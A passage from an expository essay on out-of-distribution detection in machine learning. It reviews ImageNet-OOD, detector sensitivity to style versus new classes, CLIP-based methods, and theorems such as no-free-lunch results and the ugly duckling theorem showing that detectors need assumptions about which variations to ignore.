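Most test sets of new classes for ImageNet classifiers had a related weakness, because their pictures often came from other collections and could differ from ImageNet in framing as well as content. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) instead took new classes from ImageNet-21K, because its creators had gathered its pictures in the same way as those of the 1,000 known classes in ImageNet-1K. The resulting dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes, including staplers, thermometers and sushi.

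ImageNet takes its labels from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a tree from general to specific. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky removed every class above or below a known class in this tree, since a picture labelled "frozen dessert" may well show ice cream, which is a known class. They also removed everything under "organism", because the tree has many inconsistencies among living things, such as not placing "cattle" under "herbivore". The dataset therefore contains no new animals and cannot test a case like the wolf.

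Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky also had to decide how broadly to read the known labels. A classifier trained only on "dog" and "vehicle" may have learned to separate dogs from vehicles or animals from vehicles, and the training data fits both. A cat is a new kind of thing if the first class is read as "dog", but an unusual example of a known kind if it is read as "animal". They called such cases "semantically-grounded covariate shifts". To avoid these cases, they widened each known class to the broadest WordNet category that contained no other known class, and left everything in that category out of the set of new classes.

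At one stage 5,074 candidate classes remained, and comparing each with all 1,000 known classes would have taken more than five million checks. They compared each candidate only with known classes that had the same direct parent in WordNet, as "coffee maker" and "microwave" do, which left 13,831 checks. Selecting the classes by hand took about 20 hours, and a last search for mislabelled images took another six. They dropped violas because people can hardly tell them from violins without seeing the two side by side. They also dropped aqualungs because nearly every picture of one shows a scuba diver, which is a known class.

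A viola is a different instrument from a violin, and a music shop might want a detector to flag it. ImageNet-OOD leaves violas out because labellers confuse the two. Few people would dispute the cases in the dataset, which makes it well suited to testing detectors, but three people had to remove the disputable ones first. This fits the weak version of the thesis.

### What the detectors did

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky ran nine detectors on 13 networks trained on ImageNet-1K and averaged the results. The second and third columns of the table compare new classes with ordinary photographs of known classes. The new classes in the second column come from OpenImage-O, a hand-picked set from a different photograph collection, and those in the third come from ImageNet-OOD. The last two columns use the same ImageNet-OOD photographs, but the known classes appear as artistic renditions or sketches.

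| Detector | OpenImage-O against photographs | ImageNet-OOD against photographs | ImageNet-OOD against renditions | ImageNet-OOD against sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% | 46.4% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 40.4% | 41.0% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% | 31.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 76.0% | 64.8% | 37.8% | 30.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0% | 59.3% | 36.9% | 26.3% |

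On OpenImage-O, ViM was 4.3 points better than maximum softmax probability, the oldest and simplest of the nine detectors. On ImageNet-OOD the two were level, and the best detector was less than one point ahead of both. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky examined the pictures on which ViM and maximum softmax probability disagreed most. ViM tended to flag pictures that looked like textures, and OpenImage-O seemed to contain more such pictures. At least part of ViM's lead on OpenImage-O therefore appears to have come from the appearance of the test pictures.

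All nine detectors fell below 50% when the known classes appeared as renditions or sketches. ViM's 31.8% means that, given a sketch of a known object and a photograph of an unknown one, it ranked the sketch as more novel about 68% of the time. The invented scores likewise ranked the sketch of a dog as more novel than the wolf. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky measured how often detectors reject images that the classifier labels correctly. With a threshold that catches 75% of the images from new classes, maximum softmax probability rejects 18% of the correctly labelled ordinary photographs and 42% of the correctly labelled renditions. For ViM, the figures are 22% and 69%.

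The objection about the size of the change applies here too, and they tried to address it. They used a separate network, trained without labels on a different photograph collection, to measure each picture's distance from its closest counterpart in ImageNet-1K. They then divided the renditions and the new classes into 100 subsets each by this distance, and fitted a line relating distance to AUROC for each kind of shift. For the energy score, the line started at about 86% for renditions and about 77% for new classes. The gap was similar for ViM and a detector called ReAct, but it was not statistically significant for maximum softmax probability. This is better evidence than the raw comparison, though it relies on one network's measure of distance, which may give too little weight to style.

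In one example, a classifier recognised a photograph of an ostrich with almost 100% confidence, and four detectors each ranked it as more familiar than 99% of the images in ImageNet-OOD. After the researchers zoomed in on the bird, the classifier was still 98% confident. Maximum softmax probability still ranked the picture as more familiar than 95% of ImageNet-OOD, but the energy score ranked it as more familiar than only 84%, and ViM and ReAct than about 61%.

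They also tested seven of the detectors on untrained networks with random parameters. They reasoned that no input is familiar to such a network, so every AUROC should be near 50%. The AUROCs were near 50% for the new classes in ImageNet-OOD, but blurred photographs scored as more novel than ordinary ones, and noisy photographs and renditions tended to score as more familiar. Some of the response to appearance therefore exists before any training. This cannot fully explain how detectors respond on trained networks, where renditions score as more novel rather than more familiar. The reasoning behind the 50% prediction is weaker for the nearest-neighbour detector, which compares each picture with stored training images even when the network that encodes them is untrained.

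### Subtracting the style

In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) proposed a test of whether detectors react to style, and a method that measures style separately and removes it from the score. They argued that a detector should accept a known class in an unfamiliar style, because the main goal of machine learning is to generalise beyond the training distribution. In their tests, a detector should accept both ordinary and covariate-shifted images of the known classes, and flag near-OOD and far-OOD images.

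In one test, the known classes are the digits 0 to 9 and the training images are handwritten. The covariate-shifted images are digits from postal mail and photographs of house numbers, and the near-OOD images are letters and items of clothing in much the same style as the training digits. Maximum softmax probability detected the near-OOD images with an AUROC of 96.1% in the conventional version of the test, which leaves out the covariate-shifted images. When they were included, the AUROC fell to 36.1%. The drop is so large partly because the postal digits and house numbers then made up 78% of the images of known classes.

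The conventional test required no knowledge of digits. A score based only on style separated the near-OOD images from handwritten digits with an AUROC of 99.8%, better than any standard detector Yang, Zhou and Liu tried.

Their method, SEM, assumes that a picture's features x consist of a semantic part x_s and a non-semantic part x_n that vary independently. The probability of the whole is then the product of the two, p(x) = p(x_s) p(x_n), and dividing by the style term leaves the semantic one:

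SEM(x) = log p(x_s) = log p(x) − log p(x_n)

The method estimates p(x) from the network's last features. For x_n, it uses the average and spread of each channel in the first layer, which earlier work had linked to image style. The score is log p(x) − log p(x_n), and a low score means a new kind of thing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary photograph of a dog has log p(x) = −10 and log p(x_n) = −4, a photograph of a wolf in the same style has −16 and −4, and a sketch of a dog has −25 and −19. By log p(x) alone, the sketch looks the most novel. After the subtraction, the dog photograph and the sketch both score −6, and the wolf has the lowest score, −12.

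On the digit test with all four groups, SEM reached 88.5% for near-OOD images, compared with 36.1% for maximum softmax probability. In a medical version of the test, the classifier was trained on chest X-rays from one source, and chest X-rays from two other sources counted as familiar. SEM detected CT scans and bone X-rays with an AUROC of 97.2%, compared with 21.7% for maximum softmax probability.

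The subtraction explains only part of this result, however. Using log p(x) alone already gave 87.3% on the near-OOD digits test. The subtraction mattered more for far-OOD images, where it raised the AUROC from 60.8% to 69.7%. SEM also did slightly worse than maximum softmax probability on the conventional near-OOD digits test, as expected, because it discards information that helps on that test.

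The independence assumption is doubtful for natural photographs. Wolves appear in snow more often than dogs do, and in the IS-OOD data new kinds of object tended to appear in new kinds of picture. If an unusual style accompanies an unusual object, subtracting the style also removes some of the evidence about the object. SEM also requires somebody to decide that first-layer statistics are style, but for a classifier of woven and knitted cloth, those statistics might well distinguish the classes.

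### Why different detectors react to different shifts

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, suggested why one detector might respond to a new style and another to a new class. They divided the features of a text into semantic features, which vary with the label, and background features, which do not. In a classifier that labels reviews positive or negative, "beautifully" is semantic, and "film" and "book" are background. Like Yang, Zhou and Liu, they assumed that the two kinds of features are independent.

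A density estimator, such as a language model, scores a text by how probable it is overall. That probability is the product of a semantic term and a background term, so a drop in either one lowers it. A classifier instead estimates the probability of each label given the text, which is proportional to

p(semantic features | y) × p × p(y)

Because the background does not depend on the label, the middle term is the same for every y and cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. Suppose positive and negative reviews are equally common, and the evaluative words in a review are four times as likely to appear in a positive review as in a negative one. The classifier should then assign an 80% probability to the review being positive, whether it is about a film or a book, even if the training data contained only a handful of book reviews. A detector that relies on the classifier's confidence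 should therefore miss background shifts.

To test this, they compared the confidence of RoBERTa, a text classifier, with the perplexity of GPT-2, a language model. Confidence here is the classifier's maximum softmax probability, which they call a calibration method. Perplexity measures how improbable each word is, on average, under the language model. They used 14 pairs of datasets, 12 with mainly a background shift and two with mainly a semantic shift. Confidence did better on both semantic pairs. When the training data covered five news topics and the test data added others, its AUROC was 78.9%, against 60.2% for perplexity. Perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 background pairs, often by a wide margin. It distinguished business reviews from the film reviews in the training data with an AUROC of 98.7%, against 57.5% for confidence.

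The result matches the derivation, but it includes only two semantic pairs, both of which involve sorting texts by topic. Other tests in the paper also showed that perplexity is an unreliable measure of unfamiliar style. Appending "and true is true" to an input five times gave an AUROC of 19.6%, because language models assign high probability to repetitive text and can therefore score a strange-looking input as unusually familiar.

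The AUROC of maximum softmax probability fell to 46.4% when the known classes appeared as sketches, although the derivation seems to imply that the score should ignore style in pictures as well. The cancellation holds for the true probabilities, but a network trained only on photographs may estimate them badly for sketches. Reviews of films and of businesses at least share most of their vocabulary. Model size also matters. A larger version of RoBERTa reacted much more strongly to one of the background shifts, and Arora, Huang and He suspected that it had learned some of the background features.

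### Do detectors built on CLIP still react to style?

The image experiments described so far date from 2020 to 2023 and used networks trained on a single labelled dataset. Many newer detectors use CLIP, whose training pictures were far more varied. The simplest, maximum concept matching, compares a picture with the names of the known classes, applies a softmax to the similarities, and takes the largest probability as a measure of familiarity.

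In 2025, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested CLIP on NINCO, the hand-checked set of new classes, and added corrupted images, renditions and other difficult images to the familiar classes. The AUROC of CLIP without further training fell from 75.1% to 66.2%. A conventional ImageNet classifier fell further, from 77.7% to 63.9%. The largest drop, from 76.9% to 60.4%, was for a small classifier trained on CLIP's features using ordinary ImageNet photographs. CLIP's features had not changed, so the extra sensitivity must have come from what the added classifier learned. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) similarly reports that CLIP performs notably worse on sketches after fine-tuning on ImageNet.

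Larger models are less sensitive to drawings. Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues (2025), in *ClusterMine*, used a much bigger version of CLIP and two detectors that compare a picture with the names of unrelated things as well as those of the known classes. The score is the share of the total similarity that goes to the known names:

S(x) = (sum over known names) / (sum over known names + sum over unrelated names)

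Each term in the sums is an exponential of the similarity between the picture and one name. A sketch of a dog may be less similar to the word "dog" than a photograph is, but if it is also less similar to "gasket", the share may not change much. Of the two detectors, NegLabel receives the names of the known classes, while ClusterMine finds its own by grouping the familiar images and choosing the most common dictionary match in each group.

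Adaloglou and colleagues averaged the AUROC over six sets of new classes. When the familiar images were sketches instead of photographs, ClusterMine's average fell only from 94.6% to 92.5%, and that of a tuned version of NegLabel rose from 92.3% to 93.1%. Corrupted photographs caused a larger drop, to 88.9% for ClusterMine and 86.3% for NegLabel. These figures aren't directly comparable with the results below 50% from 2023, which used ImageNet-OOD alone as the source of new classes. Still, performance evidently doesn't have to collapse on sketches. One likely reason is that captioned pictures from the web include many drawings, so sketches are less unusual for CLIP than for a network trained on ImageNet photographs.

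In all these tests, only the familiar images changed in appearance, but in practice fog or a dirty lens affects everything the camera records. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore applied the same severe corruptions to both familiar and new classes. The AUROC of maximum concept matching with a medium-sized CLIP fell from 96.4% to 81.4%. On a conventional ImageNet network, ViM fell from 87.6% to 30.3%, so it usually ranked corrupted pictures of new things as more familiar than equally corrupted pictures of known ones. A uniform bias against corrupted pictures would affect both groups equally, so the corruption must have changed their features in different ways.

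The information that separates the two groups was still present, however. Lee and colleagues' own method, DART, keeps one running average of the features of recent pictures that seem familiar and another for those that seem new. It scores each picture by its relative distance to the two averages and updates them as conditions change. With CLIP, it reached 96.3% on the corrupted pictures, almost as high as maximum concept matching on clean ones. So the problem was largely that corrupted pictures were being compared with a fixed standard derived from clean ones.

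DART achieves this by assuming that images arriving together share the same conditions and that the new things among them resemble one another. In the main tests, new classes made up half of each batch, far more than most applications would encounter, although Lee and colleagues report that tracking stays reliable when they make up 1%, after a suitable start. When they mixed five different sources of new classes, the AUROC dropped to 68.1%.

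### When is a reaction to style a mistake?

Detectors respond to new appearances, in many tests more strongly than to new classes. The strength of the response depends on the detector and on what its network has learned. Whether this is a defect depends on the detector's purpose. Hsu and colleagues counted sketches of known classes as out-of-distribution, so for them DeConf-C's 84.5% on sketches was a good result. The same behaviour would count as a fault in the new-class tests of Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky.

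Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky recalculated their results for failure detection, in which a detector should flag every picture that the classifier misclassifies. For maximum softmax probability, the AUROC on sketches and new classes was 46.4% when every sketch of a known class counted as familiar, and 76.8% when the misclassified sketches counted as cases to flag. ViM's AUROC rose from 31.8% to 64.7%.

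Which detector is better can also depend on the purpose. On ordinary photographs and ImageNet-OOD, maximum logit was 0.7 points better than maximum softmax probability at new-class detection and 2.8 points worse at failure detection. The two were about equally good at separating new classes from correctly classified photographs. Maximum logit's small lead in new-class detection came from ranking misclassified photographs of known classes as more familiar. That helps someone collecting examples of new classes, but not someone who wants a warning before the classifier makes a mistake, for whom maximum logit is the worse choice.

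Ignoring appearance isn't always safe either, since a detector may then miss the scratched parts that Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier mentioned. In the text experiments, whether an alarm was useful depended on the particular shift. A classifier trained on short film reviews labelled 94.4% of business reviews correctly, compared with 93.8% of film reviews. GPT-2's perplexity separated the two kinds of review almost perfectly, but nearly all of its alarms would have been false if treated as warnings of error. Another classifier, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, was 90.1% accurate on its own dataset but 67.5% accurate on one from a different domain. Arora, Huang and He class both as background shifts, but an alarm would have been useful in the second case.

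## Can the training data alone show which variations to ignore?

If the training data alone showed which differences a detector should ignore, developers would not have to choose them. In a simple test of this idea, a detector trained only on red squares receives a blue square and a red triangle. Which is more novel?

Each differs from the training items in one respect, so ranking them requires an exchange rate between colour and shape. A simple score is

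novelty = w_colour × (change of colour) + w_shape × (change of shape)

where each change is 0 or 1. The blue square scores w_colour and the red triangle scores w_shape. The training items all score zero whatever the weights are, so they give no reason to prefer one pair of weights to another. A paint shop would give colour the larger weight, and a toymaker whose blocks have to fit into holes would give it to shape.

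Comparing raw pixels still requires a choice, because the distances between images depend on how colour is encoded. Suppose the red square is 10 pixels wide on a white background, the triangle covers half of it, and each pixel stores its red, green and blue intensities on a scale from 0 to 1. Turning the square blue changes two intensities by 1 in each of 100 pixels, which gives a squared distance of 200. Cutting the square down to a triangle turns 50 red pixels white, which gives 100, so the blue square is further away. A standard conversion to greyscale turns red into 0.299, blue into 0.114 and white into 1. The squared distances are then about 3 for the blue square and 25 for the triangle, so the triangle is further away.

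Real training sets contain more variation than this one, and that variation might reveal which differences are harmless. A Mahalanobis detector relies on this idea. It measures distance in standard deviations, so its result is the same in inches as in millimetres, but it still depends on which quantity is recorded. Suppose the red squares are 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 pixels wide. A square 20 pixels wide is then 7.1 standard deviations from the average width, but 10.5 standard deviations from the average area. An item that is 9 standard deviations away in colour is therefore more unusual than the large square if width is recorded, but less unusual if area is. A feature that varies in training may also still be relevant. Leg length varied among the dogs and cats in the earlier example, yet it was the best evidence that a wolf was neither.

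### The simplest no-free-lunch theorem

"No free lunch" theorems show that no single method works well on every problem. *GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) proves one for detectors, showing that for any detector and any training distribution, there is a novel distribution on which the detector does no better than guessing.

The proof takes a few lines. Let A be the set of inputs that the detector flags, and let μ_in(A) and μ_out(A) be the probabilities that a familiar input and a novel input fall into A. If half of the test inputs are novel, the probability of an error is

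error = ½ μ_in(A) + ½ (1 − μ_out(A)) = ½ (1 + μ_in(A) − μ_out(A))

A detector that flags 5% of familiar inputs and 95% of novel ones is wrong 5% of the time. If familiar and novel inputs are equally common, a detector is wrong at least half the time whenever it flags novel inputs no more often than familiar ones. For any detector, there is a distribution of novel inputs for which this happens.

The training distribution itself is the easiest example to find of a distribution on which the detector does no better than chance. If the supposedly novel samples also come from it, the detector flags 5% of both groups and is wrong half the time, but nobody would call those samples novel. Read this way, the theorem is trivial, because no detector can tell two identical distributions apart.

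Now consider the case where novel inputs must lie outside the support of the training distribution, which is roughly the set of inputs that training could have produced. If the detector accepts even one kind of picture outside the support, the novel inputs might all be of that kind, and the formula again gives an error of at least 50%. Only a detector that flags everything outside the support avoids this error, and it would also flag the dog at night, the sketch and the unseen breed.

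Seleznova and colleagues responded by redefining the task as finding the support, which they define as the set of inputs that the model can classify correctly. Under this definition, a sketch of a dog is familiar if the classifier labels it correctly. This makes the problem well-posed, but only by adopting the goal of failure detection, which already determines whether a sketch counts as novel.

They also proved a guarantee that makes no assumption about either distribution and holds for any feature map h, a function that turns each input into a list of numbers. If a new input's list has a component outside the span of the training inputs' lists, and h is continuous at that input, the input must lie outside the training distribution's support. The score s is the share of the list's squared length that lies within that span, so a lower score means greater novelty.

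This looks like a way for data to settle the question without outside help, but the red squares show its limits. Let h record four numbers, for red, blue, square and triangular, with a for a colour that is present, b for a shape that is present, and 0 otherwise. A red square becomes (a, 0, b, 0), and the two test items score

s(blue square) = b⁴ / (a² + b²)²

s(red triangle) = a⁴ / (a² + b²)²

Both scores are below 1, so the guarantee correctly places both items outside the training distribution. With a = b = 1, they tie at 0.25. With a = 1 and b = 2, the blue square scores 0.64 and the triangle 0.04, so the triangle is far more novel, and swapping the two values reverses the result. If h leaves out colour, the blue square scores 1 and is treated as familiar. Seleznova and colleagues note that the method may detect every input outside the support or none, depending on h.

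Their experiments suggest how much the features matter in practice. They tested detectors on two networks that classified CIFAR-100 about equally well, one of which had first been trained on a large general collection of pictures. On the pretrained network, a nearest-neighbour detector averaged an AUROC of 92.2% over six outside datasets, and the energy score averaged 85.5%. On the network trained only on CIFAR-100, the nearest-neighbour detector averaged 83.9% and the energy score 84.3%. The networks also differed in size, which may explain part of the change, but the nearest-neighbour detector's advantage seems to have come largely from pictures outside the CIFAR-100 training set.

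### Learning when familiar and novel inputs never overlap

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved a no-free-lunch theorem showing that the difficulty remains even without the trivial case, in which an input can be both familiar and novel.

Their proof works like this. Suppose there are 300 possible pictures, of which 200 are familiar and 100 are novel, and that pictures within each group are equally common. The detector learns from 100 random draws from the familiar group, so at least 200 pictures remain unseen. If any 200 of the 300 might have been the familiar ones, nothing distinguishes the unseen familiar pictures from the novel ones. A detector that accepts every unseen picture misses all the novel inputs. A detector that flags every unseen picture wrongly flags at least half of the familiar inputs. If a share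 α of the test inputs is novel, the error averaged over all possible divisions is at least

min(α, (1 − α)/2)

This error rate is 25% when half the inputs are novel and 10% when one in ten is. A detector can achieve the 10% by never raising an alarm. A larger training set helps with these 300 pictures, but the same argument applies to any number of examples if there are three times as many possible pictures as examples.

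The theorem therefore assumes that there are arbitrarily large sets of inputs that can be divided into familiar and novel in every possible way, and that probability can shift freely within each group. Garov and Chaudhuri's generalized version replaces single pictures with non-overlapping regions of the input space, because any exact picture has probability zero under a smooth distribution. The assumption about divisions is still very strong. It allows one photograph of a dog to be familiar and another that differs by a single pixel to be novel.

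Ruling out such worlds makes learning possible. Garov and Chaudhuri distinguished two kinds of success. In the weaker kind, a detector reaches any desired accuracy given enough examples, but the number needed may depend on the unknown distributions. In the stronger kind, a number of examples fixed in advance is enough for all the distributions. The table shows which assumptions guarantee each kind.

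| Assumption | Enough examples eventually suffice | A number fixed in advance suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and novel inputs do not overlap | No | No |
| A gap of known minimum width separates them | Yes | Yes, if the familiar inputs occupy a region of limited size |
| They do not overlap, and the density of one group changes smoothly | Yes | Yes, under the same limit on size |
| They do not overlap, and the familiar inputs form a convex region | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
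| The same, and the familiar inputs have a probability density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions, even with a limit on size |

The method in the second row is the simplest. If the gap is wider than τ, no novel input lies within τ of a training example, so the detector can accept every input within τ of one and flag the rest. As the number of training examples grows, the accepted area comes to cover nearly all familiar inputs.

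A region is convex if it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points. Assuming that the familiar region is convex lets a detector accept everything between its training examples, but this may still exclude most familiar inputs. Suppose that nearly all the familiar inputs lie on the edge of a disc. Joining a thousand training examples with straight lines produces a polygon that touches the edge only at its corners, so the detector would flag almost every familiar input outside its training data. Familiar inputs cannot concentrate on the edge in this way if they have a probability density.

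These positive results do not determine what a detector should ignore. The gap τ is a distance, and measuring the distance between coloured shapes requires weights for colour and shape. If a change of colour counts as 1 and a change of shape as 3, a detector with τ = 2 accepts the blue square and flags the triangle. Swapping the weights reverses both decisions. Garov and Chaudhuri also observe that a gap may come from a difference in style or in label, so a detector that finds a gap has not necessarily found a new kind of thing.

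### Conditions for a successful detector

A year earlier, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studied the same question for detectors chosen from a limited set of candidates, such as those a particular neural network can represent. It extended a 2022 conference paper. Garov and Chaudhuri later disproved one of the conference paper's conjectures, that detection is learnable whenever the set of candidates is sufficiently simple and contains a perfect detector.

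Fang and colleagues first considered familiar and novel inputs that overlap. Suppose a violin and a viola can produce the same photograph, and only violins appear in training. Accepting the photograph is better if violins are more common once the detector is in use, and flagging it is better if violas are. The training data contains no violas, so a detector cannot learn from it which will be more common. A detector can avoid all errors on familiar inputs by accepting everything, or all errors on novel inputs by flagging everything, but it cannot do both where the two overlap. Fang and colleagues proved that detection is therefore not learnable if every pair of distributions is possible.

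A similar result has been proved for AUROC, even though AUROC does not depend on how common novel inputs are. If one source of novel pictures resembles the violins and another resembles the scuba divers, the best ranking puts violin-like pictures near the top for the first source and diver-like pictures near the top for the second. Choosing between the rankings requires knowing which source to expect.

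Without overlap, detection remains impossible under fairly mild conditions if the set of candidate detectors is limited and the set of possible inputs is infinite. For fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues found that detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures formally meet this requirement, but the number of possible pictures at CIFAR's size of 32 by 32 pixels has about 7,400 digits, so memorising the familiar ones is impractical.

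They also found a more useful requirement, which they call compatibility. If only a finite number of training distributions are possible and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when, for each training distribution, a single detector comes close to the lowest achievable error both on the familiar inputs and on every novel source that might accompany them. They concluded that different situations need different detectors and that we shouldn't expect one to work universally.

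Suppose developers declare that triangles are the only novel items that might appear alongside the red squares. A detector that checks only shape then meets the compatibility condition, but so does one that flags everything except red squares. The condition gives no reason to prefer the first, because all familiar test items in this setting are red squares, so an alarm for a blue square never counts as a mistake.

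The same is true of Garov and Chaudhuri's results. In both papers, every test input comes either from the training distribution or from the novel one, so neither setting includes a familiar class in an unfamiliar style. The theorems are about recognising departures from the training distribution, and deciding which departures to ignore requires further assumptions.

That further problem is close to what researchers call out-of-distribution generalization, in which a model should keep giving correct answers after the distribution changes. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, described it as "unsolvable without assumptions on the task at hand". In one of his examples, a model has to predict a number Y from two others, X₁ and X₂:

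Y = X₁ + noise

X₂ = βY + noise

The noise has variance 1 in both lines. The training data comes in two batches, with β = 10 in the first and β = 20 in the second. Predicting Y from X₁ alone gives an average squared error of 1, while predicting it from X₂ alone gives about 0.01 in the first batch and less in the second. A model that minimises its training error will therefore rely mostly on X₂. If β is −200 when the model is in use, a rule that divides X₂ by 10 predicts about −20 times the correct value.

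In the training data, the relation between X₂ and Y changes from one batch to the other, while the relation between X₁ and Y stays the same, so a model could learn to disregard X₂. But this works only if someone has kept the batches separate and the relation between X₁ and Y stays the same after training, and the data values alone can't establish either condition.

Arjovsky described a similar difficulty with software agents rewarded for visiting states that a density model rates as unfamiliar. The model may classify a state as familiar even though it differs in what matters for the task, or classify two similar states as different. Which error it makes depends partly on its inductive bias, the built-in preferences that determine how a learning method generalises from its examples.

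### Why unlabelled data does not separate colour from shape

A learning method needs inductive biases on both the models and the data to discover separate factors, such as colour and shape, in unlabelled data. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, where a disentangled representation is one that gives each factor its own coordinate. So the data alone cannot supply a list of factors from which people could choose the ones to ignore.

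A two-dimensional Gaussian shows why. Suppose that colour c and shape s both vary continuously and independently, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

p(c, s) = (1/2π) exp(−(c² + s²)/2)

It depends only on c² + s², the squared distance from the centre, so the data forms a round cloud. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

u = (c + s)/√2

v = (s − c)/√2

Then u² + v² = c² + s², so the density has the same form in the new coordinates, and u and v are independent too. These two mixtures of colour and shape explain the cloud as well as colour and shape themselves do. No number of examples can distinguish the two explanations, because both give every example the same probability.

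The choice of coordinates changes which items a detector flags. Suppose the detector ignores the first coordinate and flags an item if the second is more than 2 from zero. An item with c = 4 and s = 0 has an unusual colour and an ordinary shape. The detector accepts it in the original coordinates, because s is 0, but flags it in the rotated coordinates, because v is −2.8. An item with c = 4 and s = 4 is unusual in both colour and shape. The detector flags it in the original coordinates but accepts it in the rotated ones, where v is 0.

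The same problem arises with other independent continuous factors, because they can be converted into Gaussians one at a time, rotated, and converted back. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), Locatello's thesis, describes the general result as two models that generate the same data with the same probability, even though changing any single factor in one model changes all the factors in the other.

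Additional assumptions can exclude the rotated version. If the data is known to be a linear mixture of independent factors, and at most one of them is Gaussian, the standard technique of independent component analysis can recover the factors, but not their order or scale. For IS-OOD, Long and colleagues instead used edited captions to choose their rotation of CLIP's features. The captions supplied information that unlabelled pictures could not have provided.

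Locatello and colleagues also compared existing methods experimentally. The methods produced the statistical properties that their training objectives rewarded, but without supervision there seemed to be no way to tell which trained models had separated the factors well. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the work, adds that different measures of disentanglement do not always agree. Researchers therefore need an assumption to find the factors and another to check whether they have found them.

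### The ugly duckling theorem

The oldest and simplest of these results is from 1969, when Satosi Watanabe proved that any two distinct objects have equally many properties in common if every possible property counts. He called it the ugly duckling theorem, after Hans Christian Andersen's story, because it implies that an ugly duckling resembles a swan as much as two swans resemble each other.

For three objects (the red square, the blue square and the red triangle), the proof only requires counting predicates. Two predicates count as the same if they are true of the same objects. Each predicate is either true or false of each object, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 different predicates.

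| Predicate | Red square | Blue square | Red triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both red and blue all over | No | No | No |
| Red and square | Yes | No | No |
| Blue | No | Yes | No |
| Triangular | No | No | Yes |
| Square | Yes | Yes | No |
| Red | Yes | No | Yes |
| Blue or triangular | No | Yes | Yes |
| Red or blue | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The red square and the blue square share two predicates, "square" and "red or blue". The red square and the red triangle share "red" and "red or blue". The blue square and the red triangle, which seem to have the least in common, share "blue or triangular" and "red or blue", so every pair shares exactly two. With n objects, a predicate that is true of both objects in a pair may be true or false of each of the other n − 2, so every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² predicates.

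An obvious reply is that predicates should not all count equally. "Blue or triangular" looks like an artificial combination, while "red" and "square" are ordinary properties. If only colour and shape count, the blue square and the red triangle differ in two respects, and each differs from the red square in one. The blue square and the red triangle are then the least similar pair, which matches ordinary judgment.

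However, a predicate may be simple in one language and complex in another. Let "odd" mean either blue or triangular, but not both. Someone whose basic words are "blue" and "odd" can still describe all three objects completely. The red square is neither blue nor odd, the blue square is both, and the red triangle is odd but not blue. Counted in these words, the blue square differs from the red square in two respects and the red triangle in only one. If the basic words are "triangular" and "odd" instead, the red triangle differs in two respects and the blue square in only one, so which object is closer to the red square depends on the choice of basic words.

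*Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) proves a general theorem that covers both Watanabe's own theorem and the philosopher Nelson Goodman's example of "grue". An object is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. All the emeralds examined before that date are both green and grue, so they equally fit the prediction that later emeralds will be green and the prediction that they will be blue. Almost everyone predicts green, but that preference does not come from the emeralds alone.

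A better reply than appealing to simple words is that counting every predicate equally is itself a choice of weights, and not an obviously neutral or sensible one. Knowing that something is a wolf helps predict its teeth, diet and behaviour, while knowing that it is "a wolf or a teacup" predicts very little. This might justify giving "wolf" a larger weight, and some philosophers even hold that such kinds exist in nature. Either way, justifying the larger weight requires knowledge beyond the list of predicates.

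### What follows from the need for assumptions

These results strongly support the weak version of the thesis. To refute it, a method would need a basis for preferring one set of weights, one pair of axes or one vocabulary over the others, and unlabelled images provide none. Labels narrow the choice but do not remove it in the red-square case. If every training item is labelled "red square", the blue square and the red triangle still fit that label equally badly.

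Some assumptions may still be better than others, because the proofs treat a very wide range of possible worlds alike, and the actual world is only one of them. Garov and Chaudhuri note that their analysis covers the worst case, as if an opponent chose the distributions after studying the detector, and they suggest that average-case results may be more favourable. Natural pictures could be regular enough for one set of assumptions to work on most tasks that people care about. The theorems allow for this, and the good results of many detectors on standard benchmarks are some evidence for it.

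Assumptions can also be wrong, but developers can often test them. If they assume that image grain comes from the camera and not from the animal, they can photograph the same dog with two cameras. If they assume a gap between familiar and novel inputs, they can collect some of each and measure the distances. Developers often express an assumption about which variations to ignore through augmentation, adding altered copies of training pictures under the same label, and they can test whether the alteration leaves the correct label unchanged. Each test relies on its own assumptions, but these may be much less doubtful than the one being tested.

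The need for assumptions about which variations to ignore does not show that those assumptions are moral. *The Foundations of Cognitive Relativity* (1991) argues that cognitive concepts must merge with evaluation guided by the values of the occasion, which is close to the strong version of the thesis. Watanabe's count does not establish this, because it shows that similarity requires unequal weights but not where the weights come from. The toymaker's preference for shape rests on the fact that triangular blocks do not fit into square holes and on the aim of making the blocks fit. A defender of the strong version has to show that such an aim is always involved, which none of the theorems addresses.

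## Does naming the classes settle what counts as new?

Unlabelled data cannot show which differences matter, but most detectors work with a classifier whose developers have already named its classes. Even then, what counts as new depends on how broad the names are. In an example from ImageNet-OOD, a classifier that separates dogs from vehicles is shown a cat. The cat is a semantic shift if the class containing the dogs is called "dog", but a covariate shift if that class is called "animal".

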